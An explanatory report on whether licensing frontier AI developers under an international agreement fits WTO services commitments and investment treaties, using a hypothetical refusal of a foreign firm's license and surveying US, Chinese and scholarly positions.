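# Compatibility of international AI developer licensing with trade and investment law

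## What AI developer licensing is and which trade and investment rules it meets

An AI developer license is official permission that a company must hold before it trains or supplies AI models above a set threshold. States already control banks, airlines and nuclear operators in a similar way. A company shows a regulator that it is fit to operate, accepts ongoing supervision, and can lose its license if it stops meeting the conditions. For AI, the threshold would probably be an amount of computation used in training, and the conditions would include safety testing, protecting the model against theft, and reporting accidents. A state can license developers on its own, but under an international agreement a group of states would do so together, so that a developer without a license could not simply move to a neighboring state.

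A license requirement deliberately keeps some companies out of a market. When one of those companies is foreign, trade and investment law become relevant. Trade agreements, especially those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), limit how a state may treat foreign services and their suppliers. Investment treaties protect foreign companies that have already invested in a country, and usually let them claim compensation. Negotiators wrote most of these texts with banks, telephone companies and mines in mind, and how they apply to an AI license is unsettled.

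### What the license attaches to

A developer license is an entity-based rule, meaning that it applies to the company rather than to a model, a chip or a training run (the long computation that produces a model). Much of the literature on AI governance is about regulating one of those other things. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a regime that begins with notice of planned training runs and could later require regulators to approve each run. The regime would also include a "release gate", where regulators use independent tests to decide whether a finished model may go into use.

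*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also require any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) to be kept in monitored facilities.

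In practice, the categories overlap. Belfield would also authorize only developers that submit to oversight and deny the others the chips they need, which amounts to licensing developers. American bills often use facts about a company only to decide whom the law covers. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, according to the office of Rep. Obernolte, a sponsor. The Great American AI Act, the longer draft from which it came, counted a firm as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A revenue test like this determines whether a company has duties, but does not require it to ask for permission.

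The choice of what to regulate has legal consequences. A limit on chips is mainly a rule about goods, which fall under a different WTO agreement from services. A model test assesses a product, so two models with the same results should be treated the same whoever made them. Licensing a company involves assessing the applicant. A regulator can reasonably ask about management, security and past conduct, but it can also ask about owners and home governments, and foreign applicants are most likely to be treated differently on those last two points. Licensing companies does suit the industry, since international governance could, according to Belfield, focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

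### Proposals and existing practice

The best-known proposal to license AI developers is a short framework for AI legislation that US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published in September 2023. It called for an independent oversight body and would have required companies to register with it if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. License holders would have had to maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could have audited applicants. Congress did not enact the framework. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in the same period, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS, but the federal government later came to worry more about overregulation.

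Opinion in Congress has since moved again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It goes furthest toward licensing, since every advanced model would need approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft also includes emergency authority over models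 that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would take effect almost at once, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, with a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models.

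These powers to block apply to individual models, so a company that did not get approval under the MONITOR Act could come back with a safer one. Developer licensing applies to the company, which could not lawfully train any model above the threshold without a license.

None of the bills is law, but the US executive branch has already acted. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and, as Just Security notes, expressly creates no mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

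The government's actions that summer give the skeptical reading some support. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the administration had approved, as PYMNTS reported. The Brennan Center (2026) described the export controls as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. That measure treated customers, but not developers, differently by nationality.

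China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not purely internal research. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Chinese law distinguishes this filing from a license, but it works partly like one, because officials examine the service before accepting the filing and the provider needs that acceptance before a public launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Because each registration covers a particular service, the system is closer to approving individual releases than to licensing developers.

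The Chinese measures do not exclude companies for being foreign, but they allow the authorities to block services from abroad that break the rules, and they subject foreign investment in the sector to China's general investment restrictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not appear on the published lists through 2025, and Apple turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the registration rule, since OpenAI, for example, chose to cut off access to its models from China in July 2024.

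### The WTO and its services agreement

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO treaty on services, entered into force in January 1995 and binds every WTO member. It leaves members free to regulate and to introduce new regulation, but sets conditions on how they do so. According to the WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2022), the treaty covers any measure affecting trade in services, including statutes and single administrative decisions such as the refusal of a license. It also covers private bodies when they exercise powers that a government has delegated to them. This could matter for AI because the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both rely on independent organizations to verify models.

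The treaty divides trade into four "modes of supply", according to where the supplier and the customer are.

| Mode of supply | What happens | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border trade | The service crosses the border while both sides stay at home | A customer sends queries to a model that runs on servers abroad |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer goes to the supplier's country | A business traveler buys access to a model while abroad |
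| 3. Commercial presence | A foreign firm supplies the service through a local subsidiary or office | A developer's subsidiary runs a local data center and sells access to models |
| 4. Presence of natural persons | A person enters the customer's country to supply the service | A developer's engineer flies in to adapt a model for a client |

Some GATS duties apply in every service sector the treaty covers. The most important is most-favored-nation treatment, the duty to treat companies of one foreign country no less favorably than like companies of another. More than 90 members list exemptions from it, mostly for sectors such as road transport and audio-visual services. Members must also promptly publish their general rules on services trade, except for confidential information, and let foreign suppliers have administrative decisions reviewed by a court or similar body. An unpublished framework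 like the American one is hard to reconcile with the duty to publish, although the exception for confidential information might cover part of it.

Other duties depend on each member's schedule, which lists its specific commitments to open named service sectors on stated terms. Most members use a classification with 12 sectors and some 160 subsectors, which places computer services under business services. In each sector it has committed, a member has two further duties, unless its schedule limits them. Market access requires it not to impose certain listed restrictions, such as a quota on the number of suppliers. National treatment requires it to treat foreign companies no less favorably than like domestic ones.

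A commitment also brings rules about licensing itself. The member must administer its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and must tell applicants the outcome within a reasonable time. It may not undermine the commitment with licensing requirements that lack objective and transparent criteria, or that burden suppliers more than the quality of the service requires. The WTO introduction notes that this last protection extends only to what other members could reasonably have expected when the member made the commitment. This is a real limitation for a technology that hardly existed in the 1990s.

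Only governments can bring a WTO case. A company that loses its market has to persuade its home state to complain, and the home state may have diplomatic reasons not to. If the complaint succeeds, the losing state is supposed to change its measure. If it does not, the winning state may ask to suspend trade benefits it gives the losing state. The company receives no damages. Regional trade agreements, which smaller groups of states conclude, often have similar services chapters, and some open more sectors than the members' GATS schedules do.

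### Investment treaties

An investment treaty protects one state's investors when they put assets into another state that is party to the treaty. Most of these treaties are bilateral, and many trade agreements include an investment chapter that gives similar protection. More than 2,500 investment treaties and trade agreements with such chapters are in force. To qualify, a company must have the nationality of the other treaty party. Incorporation there is often enough, though some treaties also require real business activity or make protection depend on who controls the company. The company must also own an investment in the host state, such as shares in a subsidiary, a building or equipment. A firm that only sells across the border usually has no investment that the treaty covers.

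The host state typically promises not to expropriate without compensation and not to discriminate against the investor because of its nationality. It also promises fair and equitable treatment, which bars arbitrary, discriminatory or procedurally unfair conduct. Unlike WTO rules, most of these treaties let the investor itself bring a claim against the state, without help from its home government. Arbitrators hear the claim, and the two sides usually help choose them for that one case. An investor that wins normally gets money for its losses. Arbitrators seldom order a state to grant a license, but an award for the lost value of a large data center business could be expensive, and courts in many countries will enforce it.

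Trade and investment law both contain exceptions, which are treaty clauses that excuse otherwise forbidden conduct when a state acts for a listed purpose, such as protecting public order, human health or its essential security interests. A tribunal normally decides first whether the state has breached an obligation, and considers the exception only if it has.

### The worked case

Suppose that a group of states concludes an AI agreement. The parties, State A among them, let only licensed developers train or supply models above a threshold. Firm F comes from State D, which is a WTO member and has an investment treaty with A, but which has not joined the AI agreement and is therefore a non-party. F sells access to its models online to customers in A. It also owns a subsidiary and a data center there. F applies for a license, and A refuses on one of three grounds:

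1. F failed a safety audit that A applies to everyone.
2. D has not joined the agreement.
3. A suspects that D's government controls F.

Whichever ground A chooses, F can no longer sell access to its larger models in A or train such models in its data center there. The online sales are cross-border trade under GATS. The subsidiary is a commercial presence under GATS and, together with the data center, an investment under the treaty between A and D. D could therefore bring a case over the refusal at the WTO, and F could bring another before arbitrators.

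A's position depends heavily on which ground it relies on. With the failed audit, A can point to something F did or failed to do, and domestic applicants face the same test. The argument will be about the test itself. Safety audits of AI developers are still new, so F might well dispute what its audit measured, or how well. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

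If A refuses F a license because D stayed outside the agreement, the refusal does not depend on F's safety record. F could pass every test A sets and still be refused, because only D can join the agreement. This is similar to a proposal to certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. A may answer that it cannot trust an audit of a developer whose home state accepts no inspections. That argument has some force for models that F trains in D, but less for models that F trains in its data center in A, which A can inspect itself.

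Suspected control by D's government does concern F, but A may have little evidence that it is willing to show. Ownership records might settle an easy case, but in a harder one A would rely on intelligence reports, or on laws in D that require companies to cooperate with the state, and F would have to answer the accusation without seeing all the evidence for it.

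## The main views on whether trade law should constrain AI licensing

Trade lawyers, industry groups, campaigners and governments disagree about how far trade law should limit a country's freedom to refuse an AI developer a license. Few have written about developer licenses specifically. Most of their positions come from debates about AI-based services, digital trade agreements, tariffs that governments defended on security grounds, and international AI standards, so applying them to licenses takes some extrapolation.

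### Trade law leaves room for even-handed regulation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021), Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that a government can regulate foreign AI without breaking with the trade system. He says AI must be "locally responsible", meaning answerable to the government of the country whose people it affects. If France may require Facebook's moderators in Ireland or California to apply French hate-speech law to posts meant for France, it may require the same of the software that now does part of their work.

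Chander sees special reasons to watch AI from abroad. AI trained on one country's data may make mistakes in another, a risk Chander calls the Kangaroo Problem. Volvo's system for detecting large animals at first failed to recognize kangaroos, because they hop, and the company had to train it on film of them. Commercial pressure to be first makes the risk worse, and individual users see too few results to judge how good a system is.

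The chapter also answers a possible objection to licensing companies, that trade law is concerned with what a company supplies and not with how it works. Chander replies that the quality of a service is often hard to observe, so governments check the supplier instead, such as whether an accountant or engineer has the right education and experience and follows standard methods. The chapter borrows the trade scholar Steve Charnovitz's distinction between rules about how something is produced, the exporting government's policy, and the producer's characteristics. A's three grounds for refusing F fit these categories fairly well. The failed audit concerns how F builds and protects its models, D's absence from the agreement is a matter of government policy, and suspected state control is a characteristic of F. Chander's examples of ordinary service regulation all concern production methods and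 producers, not the policy of the supplier's home government, so the chapter gives A the least help if it refuses F because D has not joined.

Even an audit requirement that applies to everyone could restrict trade. Chander warns that a government can use a size threshold against foreign competitors if all local companies are likely to stay below it. If A has no developer near the licensing threshold, F and other foreign firms would carry the whole burden, even though A's law never mentions nationality. A license requirement can also amount to a ban. In one of Chander's hypotheticals, a country forbids unlicensed medical diagnosis but has no procedure for licensing an AI. F would be in a similar position if A required a safety audit that nobody could yet carry out.

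The Kangaroo Problem is a good reason to test F's models under local conditions before people in A use them. It is a weaker reason to stop F from training models in its data center, because the dangers that worry advocates of developer licensing, such as theft of a powerful model, do not come from a model being poorly suited to local conditions. Chander thinks existing rules give no clear answer to many of these disputes and that internationally agreed frameworks for responsible AI might help.

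### Licensing can protect domestic firms

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, worries more about governments that use AI rules to hold back foreign competitors. CCIA's *Rules of the Road* (2023) argues that AI takes large, risky investments, which companies recover by selling worldwide, and that each country that sets its own conditions makes this harder. Big companies may accept the conditions to stay in a large market, but smaller ones may be unable to. CCIA therefore wants governments to apply existing trade rules to AI, above all national treatment, and to extend their commitments where there are gaps.

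CCIA is particularly suspicious of thresholds based on computing power. The European Union was then considering extra obligations for models that took more computation or data to build, and most of the leading general-purpose models came from the United States. CCIA argued that such a threshold could become a "proxy for nationality" unless it rested on demonstrable risks in specific uses. This objection is central to developer licensing, which would probably use a computing threshold too. Its strength depends on the market. If A has several developers of its own above the threshold, and they face the same audit as F, the threshold is hard to call a disguised test of nationality. A threshold also has an ordinary administrative purpose, since a regulator can estimate the computation before training begins, when the model can't yet be tested.

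CCIA accepts that trade rules cannot settle what oversight AI needs, and it supports exceptions to those rules for justified restrictions. It would rather rely on regulators who already know their sectors than on general rules for AI, which counts against a developer license. But it also prefers international standards to national ones, so a joint licensing agreement might suit its members better than a different license in every country.

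The association has since made the same argument to the US government. CCIA (2025) sent the US Trade Representative a list of 516 barriers to digital trade in 61 countries, and CCIA (2026) added a section on restrictive AI regulations to another annual filing. In its *Letter for the Record on House Committee on Ways and Means* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly complained that foreign governments use regulation to disadvantage American companies in digital markets. These groups speak for exporters, and the 516 barriers are complaints, not proven breaches, but the Trade Representative draws on such filings when choosing which foreign measures to pursue.

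Academic research gives the suspicion some independent support. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, describes how governments favor their own AI industries. The European Union allows only European users to access its "AI factories", which offer supercomputers and other help with training models. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, personal data and investment. Aaronson suggests several motives, including pressure from domestic business, a wish to rely on local suppliers, and a belief that national security requires holding other countries back. Officials may also use trade to pressure another government to change its behavior, which is close to what A does when it refuses F because D has not joined.

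Most of these examples involve inputs to AI, such as chips and computing time. The closest to a license is the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of high-risk systems disclose information about their training data. Aaronson does not think the EU meant to discriminate, but foreigners could see the requirement as discriminatory because most high-risk models are American or Chinese. Aaronson also says most countries have not adopted nationalist AI policies, and that those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI. These countries are also the most likely to write the first licensing rules.

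Aaronson argues that such policies can hurt the countries that adopt them. Shutting out foreign competitors may leave the home market to a few large firms with less reason to innovate, though Aaronson acknowledges that the research on innovation is mixed. It can also erode trust among allies and developing countries, a concern that is easier to apply to licensing. Aaronson notes that the United States denied China key inputs while supplying Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian. If A refused to license F over suspected state control but licensed similar firms from friendlier states, D would have the same complaint about unequal treatment.

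### Trade rules can obstruct regulation

Consumer advocates and other civil-society critics think trade agreements already give companies too much help in resisting regulation. *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, objects to the US government's annual list of foreign trade barriers, which in 2025 included the EU AI Act. The group's main reasons are that condemning another country's AI law as a trade barrier gives companies an argument against similar laws at home and encourages other countries to look for alternatives to American technology. Public Citizen had welcomed the 2024 edition, which recognized a sovereign right to regulate for legitimate public purposes and left out several digital laws that earlier editions had criticized. It was disappointed when the 2025 edition listed them again.

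Public Citizen asked the government to limit the list to actual trade policies, such as tariffs, quotas and import licensing schemes. It especially wanted to protect laws that treat domestic and foreign companies alike. An AI license that required the same audit for everyone would be such a law. A license that F could not obtain because of its origin would look more like the import licensing that Public Citizen would keep on the list.

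An article on the website Bot Populi argues that an e-commerce agreement being negotiated by a group of WTO members was premature, because no country had yet worked out an adequate set of AI laws. Governments that accept detailed trade obligations too early may later find that they have given up tools they need. Some clauses in the draft protected domestic laws on matters such as personal data, but according to the article, it was unclear whether they also protected future laws. This is a serious concern for developer licensing, because hardly any state has a licensing law yet.

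The two sides disagree most concretely about source code, the written instructions from which software is built. CCIA wants trade agreements to stop governments from demanding it, except in cases such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where investigators suspected the company of writing illegal behavior into its product. It says regulators can test and certify products without seeing the code. Bot Populi argues that a ban on such demands would threaten transparency and accountability. How much such a ban would affect A's audit of F depends on what the audit covers. An auditor can test a finished model with thousands of questions without reading any code, but may need more access to check how F trained the model or whether an employee could disable its safeguards.

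Bot Populi also calls the WTO security exception "extremely limited" and describes it as covering nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime policy. That description is too narrow, since the exception also covers other emergencies in international relations. But the critics are right that its drafters did not have AI or attacks on critical infrastructure in mind, and that it may not suit a government that wants to act before an emergency.

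### Security is for governments to judge

US administrations of both parties have taken the opposite approach to the security exception. They hold that its limits matter little in a dispute because each government decides for itself whether it has met them. The first Trump administration took this position in a dispute over steel and aluminum tariffs, when the United States (2018) told other WTO members that a panel could only note that it had invoked the exception. It argued that the text lets each member judge its own essential security interests, that members had understood it this way for over 70 years, and that reviewing such judgments would damage the WTO's legitimacy. At the same meeting, it made the same argument in a case that Qatar had brought against Saudi Arabia, which involved no American measure.

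Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the United States as largely alone in treating the exception as entirely self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. When WTO adjudicators issued their first ruling on a security defense in April 2019, an American diplomat called it unpersuasive, but diplomats from the European Union, Canada, China and several other members welcomed it (Euronews 2019).

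The Biden administration kept the position. In a case about the labeling of goods from Hong Kong, USTR argued in *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2021) that the panel neither could nor should review an essential security measure. After panels ruled against the United States, Ambassador María Pagán said that the WTO lacked the competence to judge its members' foreign relations or the value they place on human rights, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*.

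The second Trump administration has added a practical argument. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) calls litigation over essential security "futile", because no government will withdraw a measure it believes its security requires. The administration asks members to adopt an interpretation that would end review, much as the Biden administration proposed in 2024.

The American view is most persuasive when A suspects that D's government controls F. Trade adjudicators have no intelligence service to check the suspicion, and A might rather lose the case than reveal its sources. But A could describe the other two grounds as security matters too. This might hurt the United States, since the same 2026 document lists licensing requirements among the unfair barriers that American exporters face. If a foreign government refused an American developer a license and invoked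 security, a WTO panel that followed the American approach could not examine the refusal.

### Restricting trade can enforce AI standards

Some advocates of international AI governance deliberately include closing markets to outsiders in their proposals. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that an international body certify countries whose AI regulation meets common standards, and that participating states bar AI products from uncertified countries. They fear a "race to the bottom", in which states weaken their rules to help their own developers compete. Careful regulation in one country also gives limited protection if people there can access dangerous models online from another. The threat of losing access to large markets would give governments a reason to join and to keep complying.

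Trager, Kreps and Harack made the same case more briefly in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They suggest that a few major states could begin without waiting for a global consensus. The full report explains how the group might hold together. Enforcing a treaty usually requires some state to spend political effort on punishing violators, and each state would rather leave that to another. If states had to write the import ban into their own law to become certified, enforcement would happen by default, and a state that wanted to avoid it would have to work to change the rules.

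Trager and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's government does not meet international safety standards. China accepts foreign flight-crew licenses only if the issuing country followed those standards. Worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of that improvement, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect of market bans. The report also cites more direct evidence from a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are more likely to achieve their intended effects.

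The aviation example also shows a weakness in A's second ground. American officials look at how well a foreign government supervises its airlines, whereas A looks only at whether D has joined the agreement and would refuse F even if D supervised its developers strictly. Trager and colleagues recognize a related problem, that standards set by a small club may have less legitimacy among states outside it.

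Washington's 2026 paper uses similar reasoning about trade agreements in general. It argues that agreements whose benefits go only to members encourage others to join, while open ones invite free riding. Washington therefore gives A some support on the second ground as well as the third.

### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about coverage. Chander and CCIA both think existing services commitments can apply to AI, and CCIA also fears that governments will call AI services new to escape those commitments. Their arguments mostly concern services that companies sell to customers, and training a model inside F's own data center may not be such a service.

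Hardly anyone defends openly favoring domestic firms. The disagreement is over rules that don't mention nationality but mainly affect foreigners, and over whether it is acceptable for a company to suffer for its government's choices. Trager and colleagues accept this because their system relies on pressure on governments. Aaronson thinks using trade to apply that pressure could cause distortion.

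People also disagree about whether trade law's exceptions would cover AI licensing. Trager and colleagues think the safety and security exceptions could cover well-designed restrictions, while the Bot Populi article finds the security exception too narrow. The United States would let the country invoking the security exception decide alone when to use it.

A new AI treaty might ease the conflict between licensing and trade law. Chander hopes that agreed frameworks will reconcile regulation with trade, and Trager and colleagues think that international standards would make restrictions easier to justify. But D has not agreed to any such treaty, frameworks or standards, and still has its WTO rights.

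Finally, views differ on whether a breach has consequences. CCIA values trade rules because they hold governments accountable, whereas the United States says that no ruling will make a government give up a measure it considers essential to its security. If the United States is right, D could win its case and F would still have no license, unless D had some other way to penalize A for the refusal.

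## Whether trade commitments cover AI development and AI services

To argue that A broke a specific commitment by refusing F a license, D must first find that commitment in A's GATS schedule. Most WTO members wrote their schedules in the early 1990s, decades before companies sold access to large AI models. A tribunal would have to decide whether an old commitment on data processing, for example, covers a model that writes software and answers medical questions.

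### Good, service or neither

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. The developer can build it into a car or a phone, let customers download it, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. A separate treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governs trade in goods and requires members to give imported goods national treatment even if they have made no specific commitment. If A's licensing rule applied to goods, gaps in A's services schedule would not exempt A from that obligation.

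*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, describes the choice between the two treaties as strategic because it affects which national regulations are permissible. The article argues that classifying generative AI generally as a good is untenable, and it analyzes national AI rules by treating the technology as a service.

Chen (2025), a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University, proposes a finer division in *生成式人工智能对跨境数字贸易国际法规制的挑战与中国因应* (roughly, "generative AI's challenge to the law of cross-border digital trade, and China's response"). The test is what the buyer is paying for. Under this test, a model embedded in a self-driving car is part of how the car works, so GATT is the better fit. A developer that offers text generation, data processing or model training through the cloud is supplying a service. Chen argues that a flexible test would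 leave China more room to regulate than a rule that all AI is a service. That advantage is doubtful, because the national treatment duty is wider under GATT than under GATS. The 2026 article also treats cloud access as a service.

Commitments on trade in goods can apply when content or a service is delivered on a physical object. In a dispute about Chinese restrictions on imported films, books and music, China argued that its film rules regulated content and services, not goods. It lost, and its goods commitments applied even if the physical film was not the essential feature of showing a movie. Roessler's *Appellate Body Ruling in China* discusses commentators who wondered how far this reasoning goes, and whether a paper lottery ticket is a good or part of a lottery service. The same question could arise for a hard drive that contains model weights.

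Downloaded software is even harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed whether it is a good, a service or something else. Some regional agreements avoid the question by creating a separate category. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, defines a "digital product" as something digitally encoded that a company produces for sale and can send electronically. Chen thinks generative AI services fit this definition, although the definition suits a downloadable model better than a conversation with a model on a remote server.

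F sells online access, not downloads, and that is a service on either theory.

### Which sector an AI service belongs to

Most schedules follow a classification list that the GATT secretariat circulated in July 1991, known by its document number, W/120. Nearly every subsector on the list has a corresponding number from the Provisional Central Product Classification (CPC), which the United Nations published the same year. The CPC is far more detailed, with 1,811 subclasses at its lowest level. Each extra digit in a CPC number narrows the category, so a member that commits to a three-digit group also commits to everything within it.

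The CPC is meant to be exhaustive, and each service has only one place in it. This weakens any argument that AI is too new to belong anywhere, because a service that fits no specific description falls into one of the categories for "other" services, although a member may not have made commitments in that category.

F's online sales fit best under computer and related services. This category includes data processing, which is a fair description of what happens when a customer sends text to a model and receives new text. Chen also considers text generation fairly easy to place there. But *ChatWTO* (2024), a World Economic Forum white paper written with the help of several language models, points out that members could try to prove they never had generative AI in mind when they opened computer services, a category that it says then meant business software.

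Telecommunications is a weaker candidate, since F's model produces messages rather than carrying them. But W/120 also lists online data processing as a telecommunications service, under part of the same CPC number it uses for data processing under computer services. A government that opened one category and restricted the other could exploit the overlap. Scholars have had a similar argument about Google's search engine, which they have tried to place under data processing, databases, online information retrieval, advertising and other headings. Peng concludes in *Data-Driven Platform as Service* that Google fits none of them perfectly.

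A model could also belong to the sector in which people use it. The World Economic Forum asks whether commitments on financial services apply to the output of F's model when a bank uses it to advise customers. This would be awkward for a general-purpose model, because the same service would change sector from customer to customer. It makes more sense to treat F as selling a computer service to the bank, which then sells a financial service to its customers.

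Two European judgments that Peng discusses suggest when an AI service might not be classified as a computer service. The European Court of Justice treated Uber as a transport company because it had decisive influence over the rides, but treated Airbnb as an online intermediary because hosts could rent out rooms without it. These judgments interpret EU law and do not bind the WTO, but by analogy, a developer that sells its own automated doctor directly to patients looks more like a medical provider than one that sells general access to a model. An AI developer license mostly concerns general access, so computer services remain the most likely sector.

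### How tribunals have read old commitments

WTO tribunals have dealt with new technology in three important services cases. None involved AI, but together they make it hard for a government to avoid a commitment just because the technology has changed.

In *US – Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that prevented its companies from offering online gambling to customers in the United States. The American schedule did not mention gambling, but it committed the United States to full access for "other recreational services (except sporting)". The United States argued that "sporting" included gambling. The WTO Appellate Body decided the case in 2005.

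The Appellate Body first looked at the ordinary meaning of the words, the rest of the schedule and other members' schedules, and found the entry still ambiguous. It then turned to W/120 and the CPC as records of the treaty's preparation. The CPC put gambling under other recreational services, not sporting services, so the United States had opened its market to gambling, apparently without meaning to. The American schedule contained no CPC numbers, but it followed the wording of W/120 so closely that other members could expect it to mean the same thing. The entry's meaning depended on the common intention of all members, not on what American negotiators privately had in mind.

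Before the appeal, the panel had found that GATS is "technologically neutral", so a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including mail, telephone and the internet, unless the schedule excludes one. The Appellate Body did not review this point, because the United States had not appealed it. The case also dealt with whether a ban breaches a commitment by acting as a quota of zero, and whether public morals could justify the ban.

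*China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*, which also covered films, raised the question of whether a commitment on "sound recording distribution services" applied to music distributed electronically. China made the commitment when it joined the WTO in 2001, and later barred companies with foreign investment from distributing music electronically. It argued that the commitment covered only CDs and other physical recordings, since the first online music services in China appeared in the early 2000s. The United States read the commitment as covering recorded sound "whether as a physical or non-physical product", according to *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009), a post on a trade law blog. It warned that otherwise members would have to renegotiate whenever someone invented a new way to deliver a service.

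The panel agreed with the United States, and China appealed to the WTO Appellate Body and lost again. According to Peng, the Appellate Body reasoned that schedules create obligations that continue indefinitely, and that China had used generic terms whose content can change over time. The Appellate Body drew on an earlier case in which it had interpreted the phrase "exhaustible natural resources" in light of modern environmental concerns.

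Peng thinks this approach can extend commitments too far. Almost every entry in a schedule is generic, so nearly all commitments would expand to cover each new generation of technology. Taiwan opened its market for mobile phone services in 2002, when its negotiators knew only 2G networks, and the same entry would now cover 5G and later generations. Peng also sees no clear line between a new way of supplying an old service, which existing commitments cover, and a new service, which they may not. Peng would rather have members renegotiate their schedules than leave the question to judges.

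This is A's best argument on coverage. Music delivered online is still music, but a model that designs proteins or does a day's programming may have little in common with the data processing of 1991. D could reply that data processing is a broad term and customers still send data to a remote computer and pay for the result. D's answer fits the case law better, although no tribunal has applied that case law to a technology whose abilities have changed this much.

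The third case, *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012), was about the networks that process card payments. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Outlaws the Privileges of the Chinese Payment Services Giant* explains that the panel treated card processing as one integrated service, although it could be split into parts. China's entry for "payment and money transmission services" covered everything essential to completing a card payment. Similarly, a tribunal would probably not divide F's service into storage, computing, transmission and safety filtering and look for a commitment on each.

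China did have some success. The panel found that China had made no market access commitment on cross-border payment services, though it had made one for foreign financial institutions established in China. A Chinese official welcomed the first finding. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the official believed that foreign payment companies would have to work through subsidiaries with substantial business in China to benefit from the ruling.

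### What four large members promised

In a schedule, "none" means the member places no limits on a service, and "unbound" means it has promised nothing. Members make a separate entry for each mode of supply. The table compares the computer services entries of four members that might host or regulate large AI developers.

| Member | What the entry includes | Cross-border sales | Local subsidiary |
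|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All W/120 computer services except airline reservation systems | Full market access | Full market access |
| European Union | The main CPC computer categories, including data processing | Full market access | Full market access |
| China | Hardware consultancy, software and data processing | Full market access | Joint venture required for some services |
| India | The main CPC computer categories, including data processing | Unbound | Foreign ownership capped at 51 percent |

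AI services are hardest to exclude from the American entry. It covers "computer and related services" and refers to items a) to e) of W/120, the last of which is "other" computer services. The only exclusion is for "airline computer reservation systems". The EU cites CPC numbers, which makes its coverage more precise, but it includes data processing without limits on online sales or subsidiaries. India left itself much more freedom. It could refuse a foreign developer's online sales without breaching a market access commitment, and a subsidiary could claim access only within the 51 percent cap. These commitments are minimums, and a country's actual rules may be more open.

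China's trade commitments on AI services depend largely on whether selling access to a model counts as ordinary data processing or as an online telecommunications service. China has promised full cross-border access for data processing, but foreign companies can provide online telecommunications services only through joint ventures in which they own no more than half.

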